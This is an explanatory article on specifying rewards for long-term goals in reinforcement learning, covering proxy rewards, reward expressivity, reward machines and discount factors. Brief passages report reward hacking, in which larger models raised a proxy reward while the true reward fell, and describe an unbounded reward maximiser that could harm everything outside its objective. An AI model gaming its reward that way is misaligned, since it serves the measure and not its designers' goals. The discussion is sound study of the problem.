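# Reward specification for long-term goals that cannot be measured directly in reinforcement learning

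## How a reinforcement learning system is given a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that it collects more reward over many rounds. The reward is the program's only feedback, since it is not given labelled examples of the right action. Engineers have used this method to train board-game programs, robots, recommendation systems and chatbots.

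The designer has to express everything they want through the reward, which is a single number. This is easy for a board game, because the game ends in a win or a loss and the designer wants the system to win. Many other goals don't come with a number that can be used during training, such as keeping a hospital's patients well five years from now or keeping a city's traffic moving. Training needs a reward now, so the designer has to choose a quantity that is available now and hope that increasing it also advances the goal.

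### A podcast recommender

The owner of a podcast app, for example, may want its current users to still be satisfied users in six months. Each day the app chooses one show for the banner at the top of the home screen. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a system of this kind at the streaming service Spotify. The basic terms here come from a slightly simplified version of the paper's model.

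Each step is one day. The state, s, is everything the app has on record about a user when the day starts, such as past listening, past recommendations and the day of the week. The action, a, is the show in the banner. The policy, π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. The system receives the reward, r, after each step. Maystre and colleagues give two candidates for r. The first is the total time the user spent listening that day. The second is 1 if the user listened to anything recommended and 0 if not. The choice matters because the second gives a five-minute news bulletin the same reward as a three-hour interview.

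The return is the sum of the rewards from now on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Murphy (2025) explains in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* that γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction has no fixed end and puts more weight on early rewards. In the Spotify model, γ is also the probability that a user who is active today will still be active tomorrow. At γ = 0.99, a user stays for about a hundred days on average, and a minute of listening 180 days from now counts as about 0.16 of a minute today.

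Nobody knows the return in advance, so the learner works with expectations, which are the value functions. V(s) is the return to expect from state s if a given policy makes all the choices from then on. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a first and following that policy afterwards. With an asterisk, V∗ and Q∗ are the values under the best possible policy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, define the optimal advantage as the difference between the two:

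A∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s)

Since V∗(s) equals the Q∗ of the best action, the best action has an optimal advantage of zero. Every worse action has a negative one, and its size is the expected return that the action throws away. Some invented figures for one user on one morning:

| Show in the banner | Minutes today (reward) | Discounted minutes expected later | Q∗ | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
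| Celebrity interview | 30 | 600 | 630 | −280 |
| History series | 10 | 900 | 910 | 0 |

The interview has the higher reward today but the lower return. Maystre and colleagues report a similar pattern in practice, where the shows a user is most likely to try are often not the ones the user comes back to. They estimated Q for Spotify's existing policy rather than trying to compute Q∗. This Q is the listening to expect over a user's remaining time on the app if the banner shows a particular item today and the existing policy makes every other decision. If those estimates were exact, picking the item with the highest Q in every state would do at least as well as the existing policy. In one randomised test, the new method raised the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users it affected.

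### Target, reward and value

The word "goal" can mean three different things in this example, which often causes confusion. The target objective is what the owner wants, which is for users to be satisfied in six months. The reward is what the designer wrote down for training, such as minutes of listening per day. It is a proxy reward because it stands in for a target that the designer could not measure. The value function is the learner's prediction of how much reward is still to come. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes the first two, using r∗ for the designer's preferences over outcomes and r̂ for the proxy that the system optimises.

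A designer can change the reward without changing the target. YouTube did this in 2012, when it switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), the company reported that clicks fell at first, which made the change look like a failure under the old reward, but that user retention improved in the long run.

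The value function can also be wrong, but its errors are easier to correct than a mistake in the reward. If the learner predicts 900 minutes of listening from the history series and the user drops it after a week, the logs contain the error, and more data will shrink it. If minutes are the wrong thing to count, the value function can predict them perfectly and the mistake won't show up in the listening data. Predicting minutes over six months doesn't fix this, because the system is still counting minutes. The 81% gain at Spotify is in listening time and doesn't show whether those listeners were also more satisfied.

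### A goal that a program can check at once

Mathematical proof is the clearest case in which a reward can closely match the goal. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program called the kernel verifies every logical step. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) score a whole proof 1 if it passes the Lean verifier and 0 otherwise, with a limit of fifteen seconds for the check. This score depends only on the text of the proof, and later events cannot change it.

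Target, reward and value are distinct even in AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proved three problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its target is a proof that Lean accepts. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of −1 for every tactic, which is a single command that moves a proof forward, so shorter proofs earn a higher return. The value function estimates that return, so a value of −12 means that about twelve more tactics are expected. When a proof splits into independent parts, the designers used the return of the longest part rather than the sum over all parts, so the value then estimates how many tactics remain in the longest branch. Lean's standard of correctness did not dictate this choice of reward.

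The reward can still differ from the target, because Lean checks only the formal statement it receives, which may not match the intended problem. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Bad translations did not harm training, since they still gave the system valid statements to prove or disprove. But anyone who wants a proof of the original theorem must also check the translation.

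### Four ways a goal escapes measurement

Most of the goals that hospitals, cities and app owners have cannot be checked automatically. There are four kinds of reasons for this, and several can apply to the same goal.

The podcast owner's most obvious problem is delay. A learner that waited six months for each reward could correct itself only twice a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities knew about this problem. In its standard example, a platform changes its ranking algorithm and wants to know the effect on daily active users in six months, but has only seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to judge by. Large platforms run ten thousand or more experiments a year, typically for between three days and three months, so they cannot wait for the real outcome each time.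 They predict it from early measurements instead, and one name for such a prediction is a surrogate index.

Early effects usually have the same direction as long-term ones. The specialists thought reversals were rare, and suspected that the published literature overstates how common they are because they make better stories. One occurred when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Delay also adds noise, because by the sixth month a user has seen hundreds of other recommendations. Maystre and colleagues compare isolating the effect of one recommendation to measuring what a single unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health.

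Waiting does not help when the outcome is hidden. After six months, a subscription app can record who still subscribes, but not who loves the service and who has forgotten to cancel. Well-being is even harder to measure. In *Position*, which makes the case for training chatbots to serve users' long-term well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that because this outcome is delayed and hard to observe at scale, training relies instead on plentiful signals such as engagement and apparent helpfulness. Usually, human raters compare two answers, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. This works well when a rater can judge success immediately, such as whether a piece of code runs, but less well for advice about a marriage, where a rater can prefer a flattering answer that leaves the person worse off.

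How well a designer can observe an outcome depends partly on how much effort they will put into measuring it. Anderson and colleagues point out that validated questionnaires can measure several of the outcomes they care about, including reduced regret and progress towards a person's goals. But someone has to go back and ask people, and their answers will always be far scarcer than clicks.

Other goals belong to a whole system and not to any single action. The textbook example is Braess's paradox, which concerns road traffic. Drivers cross a town by an upper or a lower route. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 1 unit of time, and a narrow road, which takes a time equal to the share of all drivers on it. The narrow road comes first on the upper route and last on the lower one. If half the drivers take each route, everyone needs 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Suppose a shortcut then opens that takes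 no time, from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. A lone driver who uses it needs only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Switching to the shortcut keeps saving time for each driver until all of them use it, and then everyone needs 1 + 1 = 2 instead of 1.5.

*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) uses this example, in which the average delay is 2 but could be 1.5, in a study of route recommenders. A route planner could measure every driver's travel time exactly, reward each recommendation for shortening the driver's trip, and still produce the slower result. The average delay can be measured too, but no single recommendation determines it. The podcast app has a milder form of this problem. Separate teams at Spotify tune the search page, the home page and the playlists for immediate results, but whether a user stays depends on all of them together.

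No finite record can show that the last kind of goal has been met. Suppose the owner adds that the app must never leak a user's listening history. One leak would show that the app had failed, but a year without one wouldn't show that it never will. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies such requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" and "eventually". It proves that a learner can guarantee, with high probability, a nearly optimal policy after finitely many interactions with an unknown environment if and only if some fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run satisfies the goal. No fixed number is enough for "never reach the forbidden state", so a learner cannot give this guarantee for that goal.

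A small example shows the reasoning behind the proof. A learner sits in a waiting state with two buttons. Each press of one button leads with a small probability p to a safe state, each press of the other leads with the same probability to the forbidden state, and otherwise nothing happens. The learner doesn't know which button is which. The probability that it sees anything happen in N presses is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, ten thousand presses give it about a 1% chance of learning anything, and otherwise it can only guess. A larger N does not restore the guarantee, because for every N there is a p small enough that the learner will probably still have to guess. The difficulty arises because the learner knows nothing about p, and Yang and colleagues list ways around it, such as making assumptions about the environment or using a goal with a fixed horizon. "No leak in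 the next year" would be a fixed-horizon goal, but it is weaker than what the owner asked for.

A gap between reward and target matters more as the learner gets better. A weak learner raises the reward mostly in ways that also serve the target, but as it improves, it also finds ways that serve only the reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), larger models earned more proxy reward while the true reward fell, a failure known as reward hacking. Greater ability does not always widen the gap. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had a smaller shortfall on hidden tests than weaker ones, though even the strongest had one.

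## Which goals a reward function can express

Training favours the policy with the highest expected return, so a reward function expresses a goal only if ranking policies by expected return gives the same order as the designer's own ranking. For some goals, no reward function produces that ranking, even if the designer can measure everything.

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which Taha reports in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be ...". A scalar is a single number. The hypothesis doesn't define a goal or explain "well thought of", so nobody can prove or refute it until someone makes it more precise.

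### Five conditions on a preference

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a preference between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Since chance affects which history occurs, the preference must also compare gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. The designer prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, they always prefer the gamble produced by the first policy to the gamble produced by the second.

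The hypothesis then becomes a claim about Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can reproduce a preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

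Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, either one is better or both are equally good. Someone who thinks that justice and mercy can't be compared, and wants a system to promote both, has a goal that violates this condition.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences, which a committee can easily have. If three managers rank three designs as ABC, BCA and CAB and settle each pair by majority vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

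Independence says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must not change which one is better. Goals that put a limit on an average can violate it. Suppose the owner of the podcast app wants as much listening as possible, provided that the expected number of complaints stays at or below 2 per hundred users:

| Option | Minutes per user | Complaints per hundred users | Within the limit? |
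|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| Plan B | 30 | 3 | No |
| Plan C | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 15 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 20 | 1.5 | Yes |

The owner prefers A to B, but prefers the coin toss with B to the coin toss with A. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained Markov decision processes, in which a learner maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another within a limit.

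Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An owner who won't accept any chance of a privacy leak violates continuity. Let A be 30 minutes of listening without a leak, B 20 minutes without a leak, and C a leak. Any gamble that includes a chance of C is worse than B, and A for certain is better than B, so no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

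The fifth condition, which the paper introduces, is called temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens to a preference when the same first step comes before both options. Write u(h) for how good a history h is, and t·h for the same history with the step t in front. The condition leads to the equation

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The first step adds a fixed reward and multiplies the value of everything after it by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can weaken a preference between two continuations but can't reverse it. The goal "Don't show the same kind of podcast two days running" breaks this rule, because a history programme is a better choice than news after a day of news but a worse one after a day of history.

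A reward can still express a preference that meets only the first four conditions. After each step, the designer could give the learner a reward equal to the change in u for the history so far. But this reward depends on the entire past, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a system with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

An earlier paper started from behaviour instead of preferences over histories. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can communicate it to a learner, Bob, only through rewards. They define three kinds of task:

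- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy in the set must earn more than every policy outside it, and in the stricter version all the acceptable ones must earn the same.
- A partial ordering of policies. Alice may call some policies great, some good and some bad, and leave the rest unranked.
- A partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This can express a task such as reaching a goal safely in under thirty steps.

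For each kind, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that may choose any direction as long as it always moves in that direction. The robot's state is its position, which doesn't record the direction it chose before.

A smaller case with the same structure as another of their examples shows why. Suppose the podcast app changes its banner every morning and evening, and the owner wants it to show either news both times or history both times. The state is only the time of day. Let N₁ and H₁ be the total reward from always showing news or history in the morning, and N₂ and H₂ the same for the evening. The two consistent policies earn N₁ + N₂ and H₁ + H₂, while the two mixed policies earn N₁ + H₂ and H₁ + N₂. Both pairs add up to the same amount, so the consistent policies can't both earn more than both mixed ones.

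Tasks like this are not rare. Abel, Dabney and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. They tested each set with an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment, which matters because they also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them.

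Bowling and colleagues reply that such tasks violate their fifth condition, because the value of the evening's choice depends on the morning's. They reject another counterexample altogether, in which Alice prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so a goal as Bowling and colleagues define it can't distinguish between them.

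### Half the time in each of two rooms

Other goals concern the overall pattern of behaviour. Suppose a cleaning robot should spend half its time in each of two rooms, and each minute it can either stay where it is or cross to the other room. The designer pays it a for every minute in room 1 and b for every minute in room 2. If the robot spends a share p of its time in room 1, its average reward is

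pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b)

This is a straight line in p. If a is larger than b, the robot earns the most by always staying in room 1, and if b is larger, by always staying in room 2. If they are equal, every value of p earns the same. So no choice of a and b makes one half the only best value of p.

The same holds in general. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, which is the state distribution broken down by action. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, write the expected reward as

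J = Σ r(s, a) d(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. With a discount factor, later visits count for less in d, but J is still linear in d.

Rewarding actions as well as rooms only partly solves the problem. If the robot earns a point each time it changes rooms, it will do so every minute and divide its time evenly. But a robot that changes rooms every hour meets the goal just as well and earns only a sixtieth as much.

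A robot can spend about half its time in each of two rooms, in the long run, by tossing a coin each minute to decide whether to cross. It needs no memory to do so. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) proves more generally that for any policy that uses memory, some randomised policy without memory has the same state distribution. It is harder to find a reward that makes such a policy better than the alternatives, because for every fixed reward, at least one policy without any randomness is optimal. Zahavy and colleagues use this fact to prove that some goals have no suitable fixed reward, such as spreading time evenly over all four combinations of room and action. A policy that always takes the same action in a given room can use at most two of the four.

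### Adding memory to the state

One fix is to add the missing information to the state. In the banner example, the state only has to include which banner the app showed in the morning. The designer can then give a reward each evening if the two banners match. For the robot, the state could include how many more minutes the robot has spent in room 1 than in room 2, and the reward could fall as the difference grows. But the difference can grow without limit, so the learner may keep reaching states it has never seen.

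A reward machine is a standard way to add a limited memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of memory states, with rules for moving between them when certain events occur and a rule for the reward in each. In their example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee yet" state and moves to a second state when the robot reaches the coffee. Reaching the office in this second state gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while stepping on a decoration in either state ends it with no reward. Because the reward for entering the office depends on whether the robot has already reached the coffee, it is not Markov if the state is only the robot's location, but it is Markov if the state also includes the memory state.

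Standard learning algorithms work on this combined state, and access to the machine's rules can help them learn faster. If the robot reaches the office without coffee, the algorithm can work out what the same move would have earned with coffee, so the robot learns the way to the office before it has ever found the coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that this method converges to an optimal policy when the learner keeps a table of values and tries every action in every state often enough.

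A reward machine has finite memory, so it can count visits only up to a fixed number, but this is enough for a strict version of the two-room goal. The machine can track the difference between the minutes spent in the two rooms, from −10 to 10, and give a reward of 1 per minute until the difference leaves that range and 0 afterwards. This takes 21 memory states, plus one for failure. A robot that gets the maximum reward will spend half its time in each room in the long run. A robot that changes rooms every hour would meet the original goal but fail this stricter version.

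The original reward machines output fixed numbers, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to random rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several ways of stating a goal, and includes an ordering of policies that reward machines and linear temporal logic can express but Markov rewards cannot. Markov rewards can also express some orderings that linear temporal logic can't.

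### Objectives on the state distribution

The other repair keeps the state as it is and changes the objective. Zahavy and colleagues let the designer choose any convex function f of the state distribution and ask the learner to make it as small as possible. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so it can have its lowest point in the middle. For the two rooms, with p₁ and p₂ as the shares of time, a suitable choice is

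f = (p₁ − ½)² + (p₂ − ½)²

which is zero only when both shares are one half.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can minimise f only indirectly, using a reward that changes during training. In each round, a second algorithm sets the reward to the negative slope of f at the average distribution so far. In this example, the reward is 1 − 2p₁ in room 1 and 1 − 2p₂ in room 2. If the robot has spent 60% of its time in room 1, the reward is −0.2 in room 1 and 0.2 in room 2, so the robot moves to room 2. As the shares even out, the rewards approach zero. In any one round the best policy may be to stay in a single room, but the average over all rounds approaches an even split. Zahavy and colleagues proved that, for suitable pairs of algorithms, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

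They also found that several existing methods fit this scheme. One is apprenticeship learning, in which f measures how far the learner's state distribution is from an expert's. Another is pure exploration, where the aim is to visit all states as evenly as possible.

This method averages the state distribution over possible runs, so it can miss part of what a designer wants. If a robot tosses a coin once to choose a room and then stays there for good, its expected share of time in each room is one half, so its f is zero even though it never cleans the other room. The reward machine with 21 memory states would stop rewarding this robot after ten minutes, because it tracks the actual run.

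### One number or several

These repairs still give the learner one number at a time. Researchers have debated more widely whether a single number is enough since Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesised in *Reward is enough* that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence can all arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. In one of their examples, a system earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help or set up a company. They also hold that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would cover these special cases.

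Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a system should receive a separate reward for each objective. Their main technical objection is that a weighted sum can't pick out every reasonable compromise. Suppose the podcast owner must choose one plan and keep it, and scores each plan for listener satisfaction and for exposure of new shows. Plan A scores 10 and 0, plan B scores 0 and 10, and plan C scores 4 and 4. An owner who cares most about the weaker of the two scores will choose C. But with any weights that add up to 1, either A or B has a weighted sum of at least 5, while C has only 4.

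This is a good objection to weighted sums, but it doesn't rule out scalar rewards. The designer could record both scores and give the smaller one as the reward at the end, which makes C the best plan. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with goals that put one objective strictly before another, such as "no leaks first, then listening time", because no single number can represent such an ordering in general. Bowling and colleagues agree that several rewards can express more goals than one reward can, but reply that each additional goal violates at least one of their conditions, in this case continuity. Whether this is a flaw in the goal or in the condition depends on whether a rational designer must accept a tiny risk of a leak in return for enough listening time.

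Several rewards together can also express the banner task. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of Markov rewards that characterises it. For the banners, one reward could be 1 for news in the morning and −1 for news in the evening, and a second reward could be the reverse. Both rewards average zero under the two consistent policies, but under each mixed policy one of the averages is negative. The designer can then accept only policies for which neither average is negative.

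Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument for keeping rewards separate, which doesn't depend on what a scalar can express. A system that receives separate rewards can learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change. It can also report which objectives it sacrificed for others, so that people can review the decision and adjust the balance. A system trained only on the combined number can't do this. The pebble collector pursues one quantity without limit, which Silver and colleagues find promising and Vamplew and colleagues consider dangerous. Nothing in its reward discourages it from harming everything else. Separate rewards don't remove this danger, because someone still has to list the right objectives, and Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would not guarantee control over a superhuman system.

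Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward hypothesis as a useful way to organise research, but want designers to know which assumptions they accept when they write down a reward. Their main example is completeness, which requires a Markov reward to compare happiness and justice even though the two may have no common measure. They add that the independence axiom excludes some attitudes to risk that many people have.

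A system that has to act will end up trading happiness against justice whether or not its designer thinks they are comparable, but this doesn't show that the designer had a preference for the reward to capture. Psychologists have shown that people often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues answer that their conditions apply to goals, not to how people behave while pursuing them.

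A designer's attitude to risk can also make memory necessary. In an example from the same paper, a learner receives a first reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer scores each policy by its average total minus four times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. This better policy has to remember the first reward, so no Markov reward can single it out unless the state records that reward.

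### How well people write goals and rewards

A reward may exist for a task and still be too hard for people to write. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared rewards with goals, which list the facts that should be true at the end. They expected goals to be easier to write. In the main experiment, 15 people watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, blocks being stacked and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they had to specify the behaviour once as a goal and once as a reward, written as a table of scores for combinations of facts and actions. A reward counted as correct if the behaviour in the video was optimal under it.

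| Version of the experiment | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos highlight facts that stop being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts only, suitcase task only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Most mistakes with goals came from including intermediate steps. Participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as part of the goal, although the robot puts the suitcase down before the end. A table of scores can give credit for such a step without requiring it to be true at the end. Once the videos made clear which facts had stopped being true, the difference between goals and score tables largely disappeared.

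Rani and colleagues scored rewards somewhat leniently. About 9% of the responses in the original version were rewards under which other behaviour was also optimal, and they counted these as correct. Without them, rewards would still lead by 38% to 18%. Participants nevertheless took about 80% longer to write rewards and reported a higher workload, and 87% said that goals were easier to specify. A separate group of 15 people predicted behaviour from finished specifications about equally well with goals (93%) and rewards (91%).

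The tasks were very simple, with six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness. Participants also saw the exact behaviour they had to specify, whereas a designer with a long-term goal usually knows the outcome they want but not the behaviour that would achieve it.

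## How far ahead the objective looks

The best policy depends on both the reward function and the discount factor γ, which sets how much future rewards count. Suppose a learner can collect a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 after 20 steps. The later reward is worth 10γ²⁰ now, so the options tie when γ²⁰ = 0.1, or γ is about 0.891. The best policy takes the 1 if γ is lower and waits if it is higher. If the delay is 180 daily steps, the options tie at a γ of about 0.987.

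| Discount factor | Value now of 10 after 20 steps | Value now of 10 after 180 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.39 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.90 | 1.22 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.98 | 6.68 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 8.18 | 1.64 |

At γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 in six months is worth more than 1 today, but a reward of 5 is not. The rewards are the same in every row of the table, so only γ determines whether the best policy waits. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal, even though programmers usually choose it alongside technical settings such as the learning rate.

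Raising γ can change which policy is optimal and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch pays 10 at once, while the right branch pays nothing, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A designer who got the same policy at 0.4 and 0.6 therefore couldn't assume that 0.9 would produce it too. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proved that even with only two policies to choose from, the better one can alternate any number of times as γ rises from 0 to 1.

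Sometimes the system being modeled determines the right discount factor γ, as in the Spotify model, where γ is the daily chance of keeping a user. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses the general form of this idea, in which the process restarts with probability 1 − γ after every step and so runs for 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. The expected total reward between two restarts then equals the discounted return. But a warehouse doesn't have a 1% chance of closing each day, so the designer of a system like that needs another reason to choose γ = 0.99.

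### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

For tasks that go on indefinitely, such as routing internet traffic or managing a warehouse's stock, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, recommend dropping the discount and maximising the average reward per step:

g(π) = lim (T → ∞) of (1/T) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}]

When the objective is average reward per step, g, a minute of listening in the fifth year counts as much as a minute today. Discounting also has no effect on which policy is best if the designer averages the discounted values V(s) over all states, weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends in it. Naik and colleagues point out that this weighted average equals g/(1 − γ), so the same policy maximises it for every γ. Standard algorithms instead pick the action with the highest discounted Q in each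 state. If a learner must choose repeatedly between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps, such an algorithm will keep taking the 1 whenever γ is low enough.

Their main objection concerns large problems. A policy is usually defined as optimal if its discounted value is the highest in every state. Some policy always achieves this, but a neural network of limited size may be unable to represent it. Among the policies the network can represent, one may do better in some states and another in others, and the definition doesn't rank them. A designer could rank them by their value from the starting state alone, but a system that runs for years may never return to that state. The average reward gives each policy a single number, so a best representable policy exists.

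The average, however, ignores everything that happens in any finite stretch of time. A podcast app that annoyed its users for a year and then recovered would score as well as one that never annoyed them. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives a smaller example, in which one policy earns 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another earns 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Both average 1, although the first policy's total is never behind and is ahead half the time.

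Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962, distinguishes between them. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted return for every γ from some γ₀ below 1 up to 1. In the example, the policies have discounted returns of 2/(1 − γ²) and 2γ/(1 − γ²), so the one that earns its 2 earlier has the higher return at every γ. A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest possible average reward, and it also breaks ties in favour of earlier gains. This is probably the closest formal match to what a designer wants if they care about the long run and have no natural discount factor.

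### Why nobody can choose a safe discount factor in advance

Every problem with finitely many states and actions has a discount factor above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove this by first showing that the value of a fixed policy from a fixed state is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. The difference between two policies' values is then also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values, and the policies' order can change only finitely often. Because there are finitely many states and deterministic policies, there is a highest γ at which any of these orderings changes, and above it the rankings stay fixed.

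They also give a formula for a γ that is certain to be high enough. It requires the number of states, the size of the largest reward, and the precision of the probabilities and rewards. For a problem with just two states, probabilities and rewards in multiples of a tenth, and no reward above 1, the formula gives a γ of about 1 − 4 × 10⁻²³, which ordinary computer arithmetic can't distinguish from 1. This is a worst-case bound, and the real threshold is usually far lower, but finding it takes knowledge of the environment that a learner doesn't have at the start.

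*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes a family of simple environments, called distracting long-horizon problems, that show how much one must know to choose a safe γ. The learner starts in a state where it can stay and earn a small reward ε at every step. H steps away is a state where it can earn 1 at every step, and the states in between give no reward. Staying is worth ε/(1 − γ) and leaving is worth γᴴ/(1 − γ), so staying has the higher discounted return whenever ε is greater than γᴴ. With ε = 0.01 and H = 180, any γ below about 0.975 makes it optimal to stay forever, at a hundredth of the available reward per step. With H = 1,800, the threshold is about 0.9974. Denis proved that even someone who knows two of the three quantities (the distance, the small reward and the large one) can't pick a γ that is safe for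 every value of the third.

Knowing the threshold may not be enough either. Just above it, the good policy and the distracted one have almost the same discounted value, so an algorithm guaranteed to return a policy within some tolerance of the best may return the distracted one. Denis ran an algorithm with such a guarantee on a small problem whose threshold he had worked out. With γ less than one ten-billionth above the threshold, all five runs ended with a policy that took the small reward, after about 26 billion steps each. At γ = 0.85, about 0.003 higher, all five found the good policy, though they needed about 100 billion steps.

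An algorithm could instead look for a Blackwell-optimal policy directly. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) constructed an algorithm that does this, with a probability of error that shrinks to zero as data accumulates, in environments where every state can be reached from every other. Often, though, the algorithm can never certify that its answer is correct. In their example, one policy averages a reward of 2 per step and another averages 2 + θ, for some unknown θ. If θ is exactly zero, the first policy is better because it earns more early on. If θ is positive, however small, the second is better. No finite amount of data can establish that θ is exactly zero, so the algorithm may recommend the right policy without being able to confirm it. Boone and Tuynman proved that certification in finite time is possible only if a single policy satisfies the optimality equations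 for average reward and early gains.

### The case for discounting

Most practitioners discount anyway, because a distant objective is harder to learn. The return is a sum of random quantities, and a longer sum is noisier. If each reward has independent noise with variance 1, the discounted return has a variance of 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. In real tasks the noise isn't independent, because an early accident affects later rewards. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), which studies language models that use tools over many steps, finds that the variance of the final return for the same action can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

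A high γ also makes the values of good and bad actions hard to tell apart. In Schneckenreither's example at γ = 0.999, the two policies are worth 1,000.5 and 999.5, so an estimation error of a tenth of a percent can hide the difference. Nearly all of each value is the average reward of 1 multiplied by 1,000. Schneckenreither therefore estimates the average separately and learns only the deviations from it. This method found the optimal policy on all three of his test problems, including one about admitting customers to a queue.

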